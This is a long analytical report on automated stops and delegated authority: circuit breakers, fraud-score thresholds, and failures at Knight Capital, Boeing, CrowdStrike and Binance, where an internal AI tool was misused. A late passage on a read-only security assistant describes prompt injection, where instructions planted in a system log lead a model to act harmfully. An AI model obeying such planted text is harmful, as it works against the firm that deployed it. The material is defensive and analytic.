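China's experience is the best-known case for the magnet effect. On 4 January 2016 its exchanges introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market hit both thresholds that day. It hit both again on 7 January, reaching the second about three minutes after trading resumed at 9:57 a.m. The authorities suspended the breaker from the next day, after four days of trading.

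*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* examined both days, including spillovers between two classes of Chinese shares. It found that the halts delayed price discovery (the process by which trading arrives at a price) and contributed to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at a small group of shares approaching their own daily price ceilings. By one measure, the ceiling's pull on prices was six times as strong when the index was within 3 per cent of a market-wide halt.

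The design of the Chinese breaker probably made the sell-off worse. The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so a trader still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell before the second one closed the market. The US thresholds of 1997 were also low and close together, and the Working Group notes a suspicion that this added to selling after the first halt.

*The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018), by contrast, found that price moves in individual shares tended to cool off as they neared their daily limits, particularly the lower one. The study used high-frequency data and a logit model, which estimates the probability of an event. But a price limit still permits trades at the limit price, so traders may have less reason to hurry than if all trading were about to stop.

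The MWCB Working Group saw no magnet effect in March 2020 because the index continued to fall after each 7 per cent halt and then settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. The continued falls are weak evidence of whether traders had rushed to sell before the halts. A Level 1 halt can happen only once a day, so the 7 per cent threshold no longer mattered after trading resumed. The index's fall on 16 March is stronger evidence against a magnet effect, because it reached 12.18 per cent without continuing to the 13 per cent threshold.

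The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices appeared to fall faster as they neared the threshold that month. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found the same acceleration across nine halts in six countries, but trading volume fell before most of them, so buyers may have been withdrawing rather than sellers rushing to sell. A panic can also accelerate without a circuit breaker. The magnet effect is plausible, and probably strongest where thresholds are close together and the next halt is long, but the US record doesn't establish that a 15-minute halt at 7 per cent makes a crash worse.

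### Pausing a single share

In the Flash Crash, some shares fell much further than the index, and a few traded for a penny. US exchanges now prevent trades outside a price band around each share's recent average price. Under the "limit up-limit down" (LULD) Plan, the band for a share priced above $3 is generally 5 per cent either side of its average over the last five minutes for larger companies, and 10 per cent for smaller ones.

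Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $25, so the lower limit is $23.75. If the lowest price that any seller will accept drops to $23.75, the shares enter a "limit state", in which they can trade at that price but no lower. If, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares on offer at the limit or the sellers withdraw, trading returns to normal. Otherwise the listing exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five, and then reopens trading with an auction.

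The 15-second wait filters out many brief disturbances. SEC economists Moise and Flaherty (2017) found in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* that most limit states ended before a pause was necessary. In the months they studied after the bands covered all shares, pauses occurred in larger companies' shares on 18 per cent of days and in smaller companies' shares every day. Prices tended to return to their earlier range after a pause, which suggests that many pauses resulted from a temporary shortage of orders. Such a pause might count as a success, because it prevented trades at bad prices, or as a false stop, because the price might have recovered anyway. Overall, exchanges later cancelled no fewer trades under the bands than under the simpler single-share breakers that the bands replaced.

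Pausing trading in many shares at once can itself cause problems. On 24 August 2015, a heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500 was down more than 5 per cent before the market opened, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading pauses that day. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares, an average of about three pauses each.

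The price of such a fund normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, nearly half of the underlying shares had not started trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, so traders were unsure what the funds were worth. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), of the fund manager BlackRock, argued that halts and delayed openings helped prevent traders from correcting fund prices. BlackRock sells such funds and had reason to blame the market's rules, but the mechanism is credible. Each pause protected investors in one fund but also made other funds harder to price.

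The exchanges later changed how they set the first band for a share with no opening trade. They used to centre it on the midpoint of the quoted prices, which could be unrealistic, and now use the previous day's close. The pauses have remained frequent in turbulent periods. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that more than 28 per cent of shares on the two main US exchanges had at least one pause in March 2020, against 1.4 per cent in January.

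*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) tested both mechanisms under identical conditions in a simulated market of software traders and found them about equally effective at containing a fall if they had the same width and duration. The price limit did worse if it moved before old sell orders had expired, because unsold orders then piled up at several prices and held back the recovery.

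Exchanges are more cautious about automation where they have less experience. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca plan to start overnight trading on 6 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026). Under the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), trading venues must have procedures to prevent overnight trades more than about 20 per cent from recent prices. If a share reaches the limit, staff at the listing exchange will decide whether to halt it, with no automatic pause, and any halt will last for the rest of the night. In the SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the exchanges admit that these price limits may somewhat inhibit price discovery. They plan to collect data from the first phase before proposing permanent rules.

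### Limits and kill functions inside trading firms

Blocking a faulty order before it reaches an exchange is better than halting the share afterwards. The SEC's Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, has required US brokers to screen orders in this way since 2011. A broker that gives clients or its own traders direct access to an exchange must have automatic controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, as well as orders whose price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must control these limits itself, so clients cannot switch them off. NYSE has described such controls, along with price bands and circuit breakers, as among the main improvements in protecting investors during volatile periods. The rule does not guarantee that a firm's limits are adequate, as Knight Capital's losses in 2012 showed.

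The European Union's rules for algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, also require firms to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. At all times, a firm's compliance staff must have direct access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does. Trading venues must have a kill function too, so that, for example, a member whose own systems have failed can ask the venue to cancel its orders.

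A person usually decides when to use a kill function, but EU firms must also have a throttle that automatically disables the trading system after a strategy has repeated a set number of times. The system stays off until a designated employee turns it back on.

| Control | What triggers it | What it stops or cancels | How trading resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The index falls by a set percentage | Trading in all US shares | Auctions, unless the market has closed for the day |
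| Single-share pause | Orders remain at the price limit for 15 seconds | Trading in one share | An auction after five or ten minutes |
| Pre-trade limit | An order breaches a limit | That order, before it reaches the exchange | The trader sends an acceptable order |
| EU execution throttle | A strategy repeats too often | The trading system running it | A designated employee re-enables it |
| EU kill function | Staff at the firm or venue | Some or all unexecuted orders | The firm or venue allows new orders |

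Firm-level controls do not undo completed trades. If an algorithm has bought $50m of shares and is about to sell futures to offset the risk, cancelling its orders leaves the firm holding the shares with no protection against a fall in price. A trading firm with no open positions can stop safely, but one halfway through a hedge may not be able to. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England (2026, in *Agents of change*) has asked whether AI trading will need similar market-wide stops.

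### From a fraud score to a declined payment

Banks decline suspicious card payments far more often than exchanges halt shares. When a customer pays by card, the shop's payment provider sends a request through the card network to the customer's bank. The bank's software scores the payment for fraud risk, using details such as the amount, the place, the device and the card's recent history. It approves payments that score below one threshold, declines those that score above a higher one, and may ask for extra proof of identity, such as a code or a fingerprint, when the score falls in between. This usually takes a few seconds at most, so no employee could review the payment first.

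Since October 2024, UK banks with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud have been able to hold an outgoing bank transfer until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order, instead of the usual next business day. They can use the time to contact the customer or the police, and must normally tell the customer about the delay and what is needed to resolve it. Liability law determines who pays for the consequences of a wrongful hold.

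Card fraud is rare enough for false alarms to be a serious problem. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2024 Report on Payment Fraud* put it at about 0.015 per cent of card payments by number in the first half of 2023, or about one in 6,700. Figures for false declines are much rougher. *Solving the "False Positives" Problem in Fraud Prediction* (Wedge and colleagues, 2017) cited estimates that only one in five payments flagged as fraud was fraudulent, and that about one in six customers had had a valid payment declined in the past year. The paper's model, which drew on more of each card's history, produced 54 per cent fewer false positives than a large bank's existing system on 1.85 million payments.

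A customer can often reverse a false decline by confirming the payment in an app and trying again. If that fails, the customer may have to phone the bank or use another card, the shop may lose the sale, and the bank loses its fee and perhaps the customer's loyalty. The harm may be much greater than average for someone with only one card who is stranded at a petrol station at night.

### Moving the threshold

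Suppose a bank processes a million card payments, of which 150 are fraudulent, in line with the European rate. Each missed fraud costs the bank €100 and each false decline costs it €5. Its software scores every payment from 0 to 999, and the bank declines any that score above its threshold. The detection rates and costs are illustrative.

| Threshold | Frauds stopped | Frauds missed | Honest payments declined | Total cost |
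|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 60 | 90 | 100 | €9,500 |
| 900 | 90 | 60 | 500 | €8,500 |
| 800 | 120 | 30 | 2,000 | €13,000 |

The middle threshold costs the least. Lowering it from 900 to 800 stops another 30 frauds, saving €3,000, but also declines another 1,500 honest payments at a cost of €7,500. The lower threshold would save money only if a false decline cost less than €2. A bank that lets customers release payments with one tap might well reduce that cost to €1, and could then use a stricter threshold. As with the payment server, more stops are justified when they are easier to reverse.

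The calculation includes only the bank's costs. If a declined customer leaves a shop without buying a €60 jacket, the shop loses the profit, and the bank may never hear about it. The best threshold for the bank can therefore be too strict for shops and customers. It can also be too lenient if the shop bears the loss from fraud, because the bank then has less reason to stop it.

Published totals of prevented fraud also cover only the fraudulent payments that banks stopped. UK Finance, the banking trade body, reported in its *Annual Fraud Report 2025* that banks had prevented £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024, or 67p of every pound that criminals tried to steal this way. Judging the thresholds behind that figure would also require the number of honest payments that banks blocked.

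Banks can measure their mistakes better than exchanges can. Customers often confirm that a declined payment was genuine. A bank can also approve a small random sample of low-value payments that it would otherwise decline, then see how many turn out to be fraudulent. The sample costs the bank some money, but it shows roughly what would have happened if similar declined payments had gone through. Exchanges have no such comparison for a halted market.

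### Why people accepted these stops

Market halts avoid many of the problems that make managers reluctant to delegate. The exchanges publish the thresholds, so traders know beforehand what will stop the market and for how long. Most halts last minutes and end with a routine auction. Since all exchanges must halt together, none loses business to a competitor that stays open, and no executive has to defend halting alone. An exchange that halts after a 7 per cent fall is following a rule that the SEC approved, even if the halt later seems unnecessary.

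The SEC approved the permanent rules on the condition that the exchanges keep showing that the circuit breakers work. The exchanges must take part in industry-wide tests, report within six months of any halt and review the breakers after a 5 per cent market fall. By the time of the approval, the industry had spent more than 30 years adjusting the thresholds, including after one widely criticised false stop.

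Card blocks gained acceptance under different conditions. Banks keep their scoring rules secret because fraudsters would exploit them, and the rules treat customers unequally, since frequent travelers may trigger more false declines than others. But a decline affects only one payment, the customer can usually reverse it, and banks see enough payments every day to find and correct errors quickly. Regulators have also encouraged blocking. EU rules, for example, require payment firms to monitor transactions for signs of fraud.

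A bank that wants software to isolate its payment servers can copy some of this, particularly the quick restart. But publishing its detection thresholds would help attackers, and real attacks are too rare to provide the feedback that card fraud does. No rule makes every bank isolate its servers at the same moment, so a manager whose software stops payments by mistake will have to defend that decision alone.

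## Accident investigations: missing stops, wrong actions and cascades

On 1 August 2012, a software error at the US broker Knight Capital caused it to accumulate unwanted shares in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to the system sending the orders, so it could not stop them automatically, and the unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit. Other accidents were caused by an automatic action rather than the lack of one.

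### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

Knight accounted for about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. Its router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the router still contained a function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

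In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched on the old code. Starting on 27 July, a technician installed the new code in stages but missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

| Time on 1 August | What happened | Who or what could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| From 8:01 a.m. | An internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" | Staff, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them |
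| 9:30 a.m. | The market opened and the eighth server began sending orders without stopping | Staff only, since no automatic limit applied to the router's output |
| Soon afterwards | Senior staff saw a large position building up | Staff, but they had no procedure for disconnecting the router |
| During the next 45 minutes | Technicians removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then made the same error | The technicians, who were looking for the fault while the router kept trading |
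| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stopped the orders | Staff |

By then the router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short another $3.15 billion, and it lost more than $460 million.

An automatic limit on the firm's total positions would have prevented most of the loss. The router built up $6.65 billion in positions in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second, so at a steady pace it would have passed the $2 million limit within a second. A limit that low might have caused false stops, because the account also held positions from other sources. But even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, and at the same rate of loss the error would have cost about $7 million. Knight could also have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a control the SEC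 found missing.

Knight had a risk monitor, but it showed positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also lagged when trading was heavy. One of Knight's trading groups had a control that automatically shut down certain strategies when they passed their profit-and-loss limits, so the firm knew how to build one.

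Knight's managers had not looked for the gap either. When the Market Access Rule came into force, the compliance department listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 another Knight system had used test data to generate real quotes, costing the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could also send erroneous orders.

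### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system with too much power to act on bad information. Boeing had added the software, called MCAS, to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when its nose was unusually high. If a sensor indicated a steep angle to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but MCAS could act again five seconds after they released the switches.

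On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high. The crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off electric power to the stabiliser and landed safely. The next morning's crew did not switch it off. The aircraft's software pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft hit the Java Sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

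Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its final report a year later that Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted stabiliser movement, which helped to justify using a single sensor. But the pilots' manuals and training did not describe MCAS, and the faulty sensor also set off several other warnings, which made the real problem harder to identify. The crew had the authority to disconnect the system, but they needed to know what was happening to use that authority.

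After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration reminded pilots how to disconnect the stabiliser. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew disconnected it after another false sensor reading, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the stabiliser was extremely hard to move by hand. The crew appears to have restored electric power to the stabiliser a few minutes later. The software pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

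Ethiopian investigators attributed the crash to the software's repeated commands. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that these were part of the cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures and that the investigators had paid too little attention to this. Both views may be right. An override that works only if the crew quickly diagnoses the problem while controlling the aircraft's speed is still weak protection against software that can keep repeating its commands.

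Boeing's redesign kept the software but limited its authority. MCAS now compares readings from the two sensors and does not act if they differ substantially. It can act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. US regulators allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, 20 months after grounding it.

### The blackout of August 2003

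A relay is much simpler than MCAS. It measures conditions on a power line and disconnects the line if they indicate a fault such as a short circuit. On 14 August 2003, relays across the north-eastern United States and Ontario disconnected lines one after another, and about 50 million people lost power. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force traced the start of the blackout to the area served by the Ohio utility FirstEnergy.

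| Time on 14 August | What happened | Who or what held authority |
|---|---|---|
| 2:14 p.m. | The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room failed without warning | Operators, who did not know that they had lost their alarms |
| 3:05 to 3:41 p.m. | Three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected | Relays, responding to real faults |
| 3:39 to 4:05 p.m. | Smaller lines took on more power, overloaded and disconnected | Relays, while operators were still working out what was wrong |
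| 4:05:57 p.m. | A major line, Sammis–Star, disconnected without a fault | A relay responding to high current and low voltage |
| By 4:13 p.m. | Lines and generators had disconnected across the region | Relays and generator protection, too fast for operators to intervene |

The relay on the Sammis–Star line worked as designed. Relays of this type detect short circuits by dividing voltage by current, because a short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current. A heavy overload can do the same. Suppose a relay disconnects a line when the ratio falls below 65 per cent of normal. If an overload lowers the voltage to 90 per cent of normal and raises the current to 150 per cent, the ratio falls to 60 per cent, and the relay disconnects a line that has no short circuit. The power then moves to other lines, which makes their relays more likely to disconnect them for the same reason.

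The Task Force estimated that FirstEnergy's operators could have prevented the cascade by cutting power to customers around Cleveland and Akron, removing about 1,500 megawatts of demand, before the Sammis–Star line disconnected. The operators had the authority to do this but lacked the information to see that it was necessary. Equipment that cut demand automatically when the voltage fell could have done it, but the area had none.

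The relays also protected lines and generators from serious damage, so utilities could restore most of the power within days. Without them, the outage might have lasted much longer. US rules later required relays on major lines to tolerate heavier overloads, which gives operators more time to respond.

Automated security software could cause a small cascade at a bank. Suppose ten payment servers each run at 70 per cent of capacity, and the software isolates one that looks suspicious. The remaining servers then run at 78 per cent, rising to 88 per cent after a second isolation and 100 per cent after a third. Payments slow down, and if the software treats slow or unusual behaviour as a sign of malware, it may isolate a fourth server. Each isolation could seem justified if the software assesses only one server at a time. The bank could avoid this by requiring a person to approve any isolation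 after the second, provided someone can respond quickly.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike sells security software that can block malicious programs on its customers' computers. The software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a serious error in it can crash the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released an update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 to gather data on possible new attack techniques. Windows computers that received the update crashed, and crashed again when they restarted.

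The cause was a counting error. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new type of detection rule, introduced that February, was defined as having 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never checked it. One of the rules released in July did require a check, and the software tried to read memory beyond the end of its list of inputs.

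An automatic checker had approved the update, but it wrongly expected 21 inputs, as did the rule it was checking. A second copy of the checker would not have helped. A test on a real Windows computer running the software would probably have exposed the fault by crashing the computer.

Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* notes that these were less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices, yet the update seriously disrupted hospitals and airlines. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* reports that it also disrupted banking. Large organisations that needed strong security had bought the same product, and machines failed at many of them within the same hour or so.

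CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but a computer that crashes on startup may be unable to download a fix, so staff had to repair many machines by hand. About 99 per cent of the Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

Customers had given CrowdStrike a good deal of authority over their computers. They could run an older version of the main software, but this did not delay these smaller, more frequent updates. A bank that ran an older version as a precaution could therefore receive the faulty file as soon as everyone else.

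A staged rollout sends an update to a small group of machines first, and to more only if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 per cent of the machines that later crashed, and had stopped there, it would have disabled about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. Staging leaves the last machines to get an update exposed to new attacks for longer, but this update was mainly for gathering data, so a delay of several hours would probably have done little harm.

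CrowdStrike now releases such updates to successively larger groups. Between releases it waits and collects data on crashes and false alarms, and it can reverse the update if it finds a problem. The company also tests every new rule in the software that will run it. It has corrected the input count and now prevents the software from reading past the end of the list. Two outside firms began reviewing its code.

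Installing software in stages helps only if the first stage resembles real use and a person or program looks for faults before the next one. Knight installed its software over several days, but nobody checked each server, and customers did not use the new code until the morning it failed.

CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over when and where they receive updates. A bank can now let other firms try an update first, which may be wise for payment servers. But if every firm waited, nobody would find the faults, and attackers would have longer to exploit machines without the new protection.

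### The Binance theft

Attackers who take over an automated system gain whatever authority its owner gave it. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation attributed the theft to North Korea, which denied it.

The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises Binance's initial findings. In June an engineer looking for an AI coding tool downloaded tampered software. Binance detected this and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. In September they gained access to another engineer's computer through a fake job interview. On 20 October they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines, one of which had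 permission to run new programs on Binance's systems. Nine days later they used this permission to reach the service that authorises transfers from the wallets.

The transfers bypassed Binance's normal withdrawal process, so any checks in that process could not stop them. Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) reports that the thieves moved about 233 million XRP out of five wallets between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC. They also gave themselves standing permission to move funds on the Ethereum network, and this permission still worked after Binance suspended withdrawals.

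Binance revoked the permission at 00:10 UTC, about four hours after the first transfers. It took that long partly because Binance had split control of its wallets among several parties so that nobody could empty them with a single stolen key. Revoking the permission therefore also required more than one key. Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* puts the last unauthorised transaction shortly before midnight. Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

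Firms that grant authority to software therefore need to practise taking it back, including when an attacker is using it. A limit on the value the authorisation service could approve within a few minutes might also have reduced the loss, as a position limit would have at Knight. The limit would have had to be kept where the attackers could not change it.

### How much AI mattered

People who disagree about AI's part in the theft are often discussing different systems, either AI that the attackers may have used or Binance's own AI tool. Before Binance published its findings, security specialists quoted in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) saw no evidence that the attackers had used AI. Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder and main shareholder, later said that AI could have shortened the attackers' search for weaknesses from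 months to a day. He has an interest in making the attack look formidable, but he also blamed Binance's senior leaders for becoming complacent, according to Infobae's *El fundador de Binance reconoció que la “complacencia” de los líderes* (2026).

The evidence about Binance's own tool is stronger, because the company reported that the attackers had used it. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the use of this tool the new part of the attack. In UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*, he says the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the malicious file and excessive permissions, did not need a language model. Yi He, Binance's co-chief executive, said in UDN's *AI 成為資安雙面刃 CZ 與何一談幣安駭客事件與產業防線* that the exchange had encouraged staff to use AI but had given it overly loose permissions. Binance now runs such tools in isolated environments and manages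 AI permissions separately.

Binance has not disclosed which function of the tool the attackers abused. They may have manipulated an AI model into doing something harmful, or they may simply have used the tool's access to other computers. In the second case, an ordinary administrative program with the same permissions would have been about as useful. Binance's remedy makes sense either way, since a tool with narrower permissions is less useful to an attacker.

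### Comparing the failures

These accidents do not support a general preference for more automation or for less.

| Case | Main fault | What else contributed | Whether people could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Too little automation, because no limit could stop the router | Poor information, including unread emails and a monitor without limits | Yes, by disconnecting the router at any point in the 45 minutes |
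| Boeing 737 MAX | Too much authority, because software could act repeatedly on one sensor | Poor information about how the software worked | Yes, but only with a quick diagnosis and the right procedure |
| 2003 blackout | Common dependence, because each lost line overloaded others | Failed alarms and no automatic cuts in demand | Yes, until about 4:05 p.m., but hardly afterwards |
| CrowdStrike | Common dependence, because millions of machines took the same file at once | Too little automation, because no system staged or halted the release | Only on machines that had not yet received the file |
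| Binance | Too much authority, because the attackers inherited broad permissions | Poor information, because nobody spotted the intruders in time | Before the theft, but hardly in its first four minutes |

Most of the systems lacked a limit on the total effect of their actions. Knight's router could send any number of orders, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly, and CrowdStrike could update every machine at once. Software can enforce such a limit by counting, without judging whether each action is right, so the limit is cheap to build and easy to explain to a supervisor.

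A bank could limit how many payment servers its software may isolate in an hour. But a real attack might reach 20 servers in that time, and a limit of two would leave 18 of them connected. The bank would have to decide whether the software should then stop and call an analyst or switch to a different action, such as blocking new connections between all servers. Relays had a further problem because each monitored only its own line. The bank's software would need data from the whole system to count isolated servers correctly.

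Human approval would have helped in some cases more than others. A person could easily have checked CrowdStrike's first deployment ring before allowing the next one. Requiring a person to approve each of Knight's orders would have made the router useless, and requiring pilots to approve each MCAS movement would have added another alert to an already confusing cockpit. People were present in all five cases, and several saw signs of trouble, but they were often unsure what to disconnect or how bad the situation had to be before they should do it.

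### What accident reports leave out

Investigators study disasters that happened, so their reports contain little about those that automation prevented. Suppose security software at many banks isolates 1,000 servers in a year, 900 of them correctly. If two of the 100 mistaken isolations cause outages that lead to public inquiries, there will be two detailed reports of harmful automation and probably none about the 900 attacks the software contained. The published count of F-16 rescues has the opposite bias because it includes only successes.

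The same gap affects how people judge fast security updates. CrowdStrike measured how many machines its faulty file took offline, but not how many attacks its earlier updates had stopped because they arrived quickly. Binance reported that it had detected and blocked 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, but that figure does not separate attacks stopped by software alone from those stopped by staff.

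The reports also differ in independence. Governments investigated the air crashes and the blackout, but CrowdStrike and Binance, which had reputations to protect, explained their own failures. Binance's findings are preliminary, and iProUP's *Binance alerta por los hackeos con IA* names three outside firms that are reviewing its security. The SEC's account of Knight comes from a settlement in which the firm neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

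Hindsight makes the missing safeguard look more obvious than it was. Knight's staff routinely received messages like the 97 emails they ignored, without disaster, so ignoring them looks more careless now than it would have at the time. Adding an alarm for every warning an investigator later finds could leave operators with more alarms than they can read. To judge whether a new automatic stop is worthwhile, a firm also needs records from ordinary days, including how often the stop would have acted when nothing was wrong.

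## Surveys and pilots: what firms let automated systems do today

Firms rarely publish records of what their automated systems do day to day, so most evidence about how much authority firms give these systems comes from surveys. Many of the survey sponsors sell the software, and the results depend heavily on the wording of the questions.

### Security operations centres

Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) asked security professionals how much autonomy AI has in their security operations centre. Fourteen per cent said it could act independently, including taking some steps to contain an attack or repair the damage. Another 70 per cent said it could act with human approval, and 13 per cent said it only made recommendations. Darktrace sells security software that can stop attacks automatically, so it gains if customers who now require human approval let AI act independently.

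The answers varied with the respondent's job. Among chief information security officers, 18 per cent said AI could act independently, compared with 9 per cent of threat analysts. Five per cent of the officers said AI was limited to recommendations, compared with 27 per cent of the analysts. Darktrace suspects that executives overestimate what their organisations have deployed. If so, surveys of leaders alone will overstate how much firms delegate. But the officers and analysts may have worked for different organisations, so part of the gap may be real.

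Each respondent also had to give one answer for the whole centre. A bank that lets software isolate staff laptops by itself, but requires approval for payment servers, could fit either of the top two categories. And "some remediation actions" might mean only deleting a suspicious email. The share of firms that would let AI isolate a payment server is probably well below 14 per cent.

In Torq's *2026 AI SOC Leadership Report Highlights* (2026), 92 per cent of the more than 450 security leaders surveyed were confident in AI for containment, but only 37 per cent used it for this. Torq, which sells an AI platform for security operations, calls trust the limiting factor. But the gap was just as wide for triage, the sorting of alarms by urgency, where 97 per cent were confident in AI and 35 per cent used it. Triage can be purely advisory, so if reluctance to give up control were the main obstacle,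 AI use should be much lower for containment, yet it was slightly higher. Budgets, or the difficulty of connecting AI to older systems, may explain more of the gap than Torq suggests.

Only 3 per cent of Torq's respondents wanted human approval for everything, and 72 per cent were comfortable with autonomous AI on alerts of medium severity or below. This is compatible with Darktrace's 70 per cent, because Torq asked about leaders' preferences and Darktrace asked about their centres' current practice. However, severity is a poor basis for granting authority because it describes the suspected attack, not the disruption a response could cause. A medium-severity alert can come from a payment server at noon on payday, when an automated response could interrupt many payments.

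An annual survey by SANS, an organisation that trains security staff, found that 79 per cent of security operations centres use AI tools but only 36 per cent have built them into a defined workflow (SANS, 2026). The security vendor Elastic promotes the survey on its website. Without a defined workflow, analysts may be consulting AI on their own initiative, and their employer has set no limits on what the AI can do. SANS worries most about analysts trusting a bad tool, a form of automation bias that rules about autonomous action would not prevent.

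*Empirical Study on Automation, AI Trust, and Framework Readiness* (2025) reports the answers of 194 US cybersecurity professionals to yes-or-no questions asked in September and October 2025. Falowo and Bou Abdo of the University of Cincinnati ran the survey and had no product to sell.

| Question, in short | Yes |
|---|---|
| Has automation significantly cut the time to detect or respond to incidents? | 92% |
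| Is your organisation integrating AI agents into incident response? | 84% |
| Would you support autonomous triage and containment without analyst oversight? | 37% |
| Do the benefits of AI-driven automation outweigh the risks of false alarms and misses? | 17% |
| Do you trust AI to decide without human intervention when the stakes are high? | 13% |

Almost everyone agreed that automation was faster, so their doubts were about mistakes. At least 20 per cent of respondents must have supported autonomous triage and containment while denying that the benefits of automation outweighed its risks. These answers seem to conflict, but some respondents may have had different systems in mind for each. The question about containment also covered triage, so anyone who would let software isolate a laptop but not dismiss an alarm could not answer it accurately.

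The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn and professional associations, which tends to attract people interested in the subject. They calculated that 140 responses would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, but this calculation assumes random sampling and a result near 10 per cent. Even with a random sample of 194, the margin on the 37 per cent figure would be about 7 points.

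### A pilot with read-only AI

*How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* (American Banker, 2026) describes an assistant that two security engineers, Ankit Gupta of the car lender Exeter Finance and Shilpi Mittal of Tyson Foods, built from a large language model and tested in their companies' security operations centres. They presented it at the RSAC security conference in March 2026. The assistant could read data but not change anything. It collected evidence that analysts had previously searched for in five to seven separate tools, summarised the alert, drafted messages and suggested what to look up next. It had to support every claim with evidence, and an analyst had to approve any response.

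The average time to detect a threat fell by 36 per cent and the average time to respond by 22 per cent. False positives fell by 16 percentage points. Gupta attributed these gains to documentation and evidence gathering rather than to autonomous response. When the engineers asked the model to make decisions or act on alerts, it created new incidents.

One danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Language models do not reliably separate instructions from data, so a line planted in a system log could lead a model to take a harmful action. With a read-only assistant, the same attack can still produce a misleading summary, but an analyst has a chance to notice it before acting on it.

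These results come from the people who built the tool, and two companies are a small sample. They still affect the payment-server calculation in two opposing ways. If damage grows steadily with time, a 22 per cent faster response reduces the loss from a real attack from $5m to about $3.9m. Automatic isolation is then cheaper only if a false stop costs less than about $1.3m, instead of $1.57m. But if the fall in false positives means that 64 per cent of alarms are false instead of 80 per cent, the limit rises to about $2.9m, because more of the isolations would be justified. Fewer false positives therefore strengthen the case for automatic isolation more than a faster response weakens it. The program that isolates the server could follow simple, fixed rules, even if a language model gathers the evidence.

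### AI agents in finance

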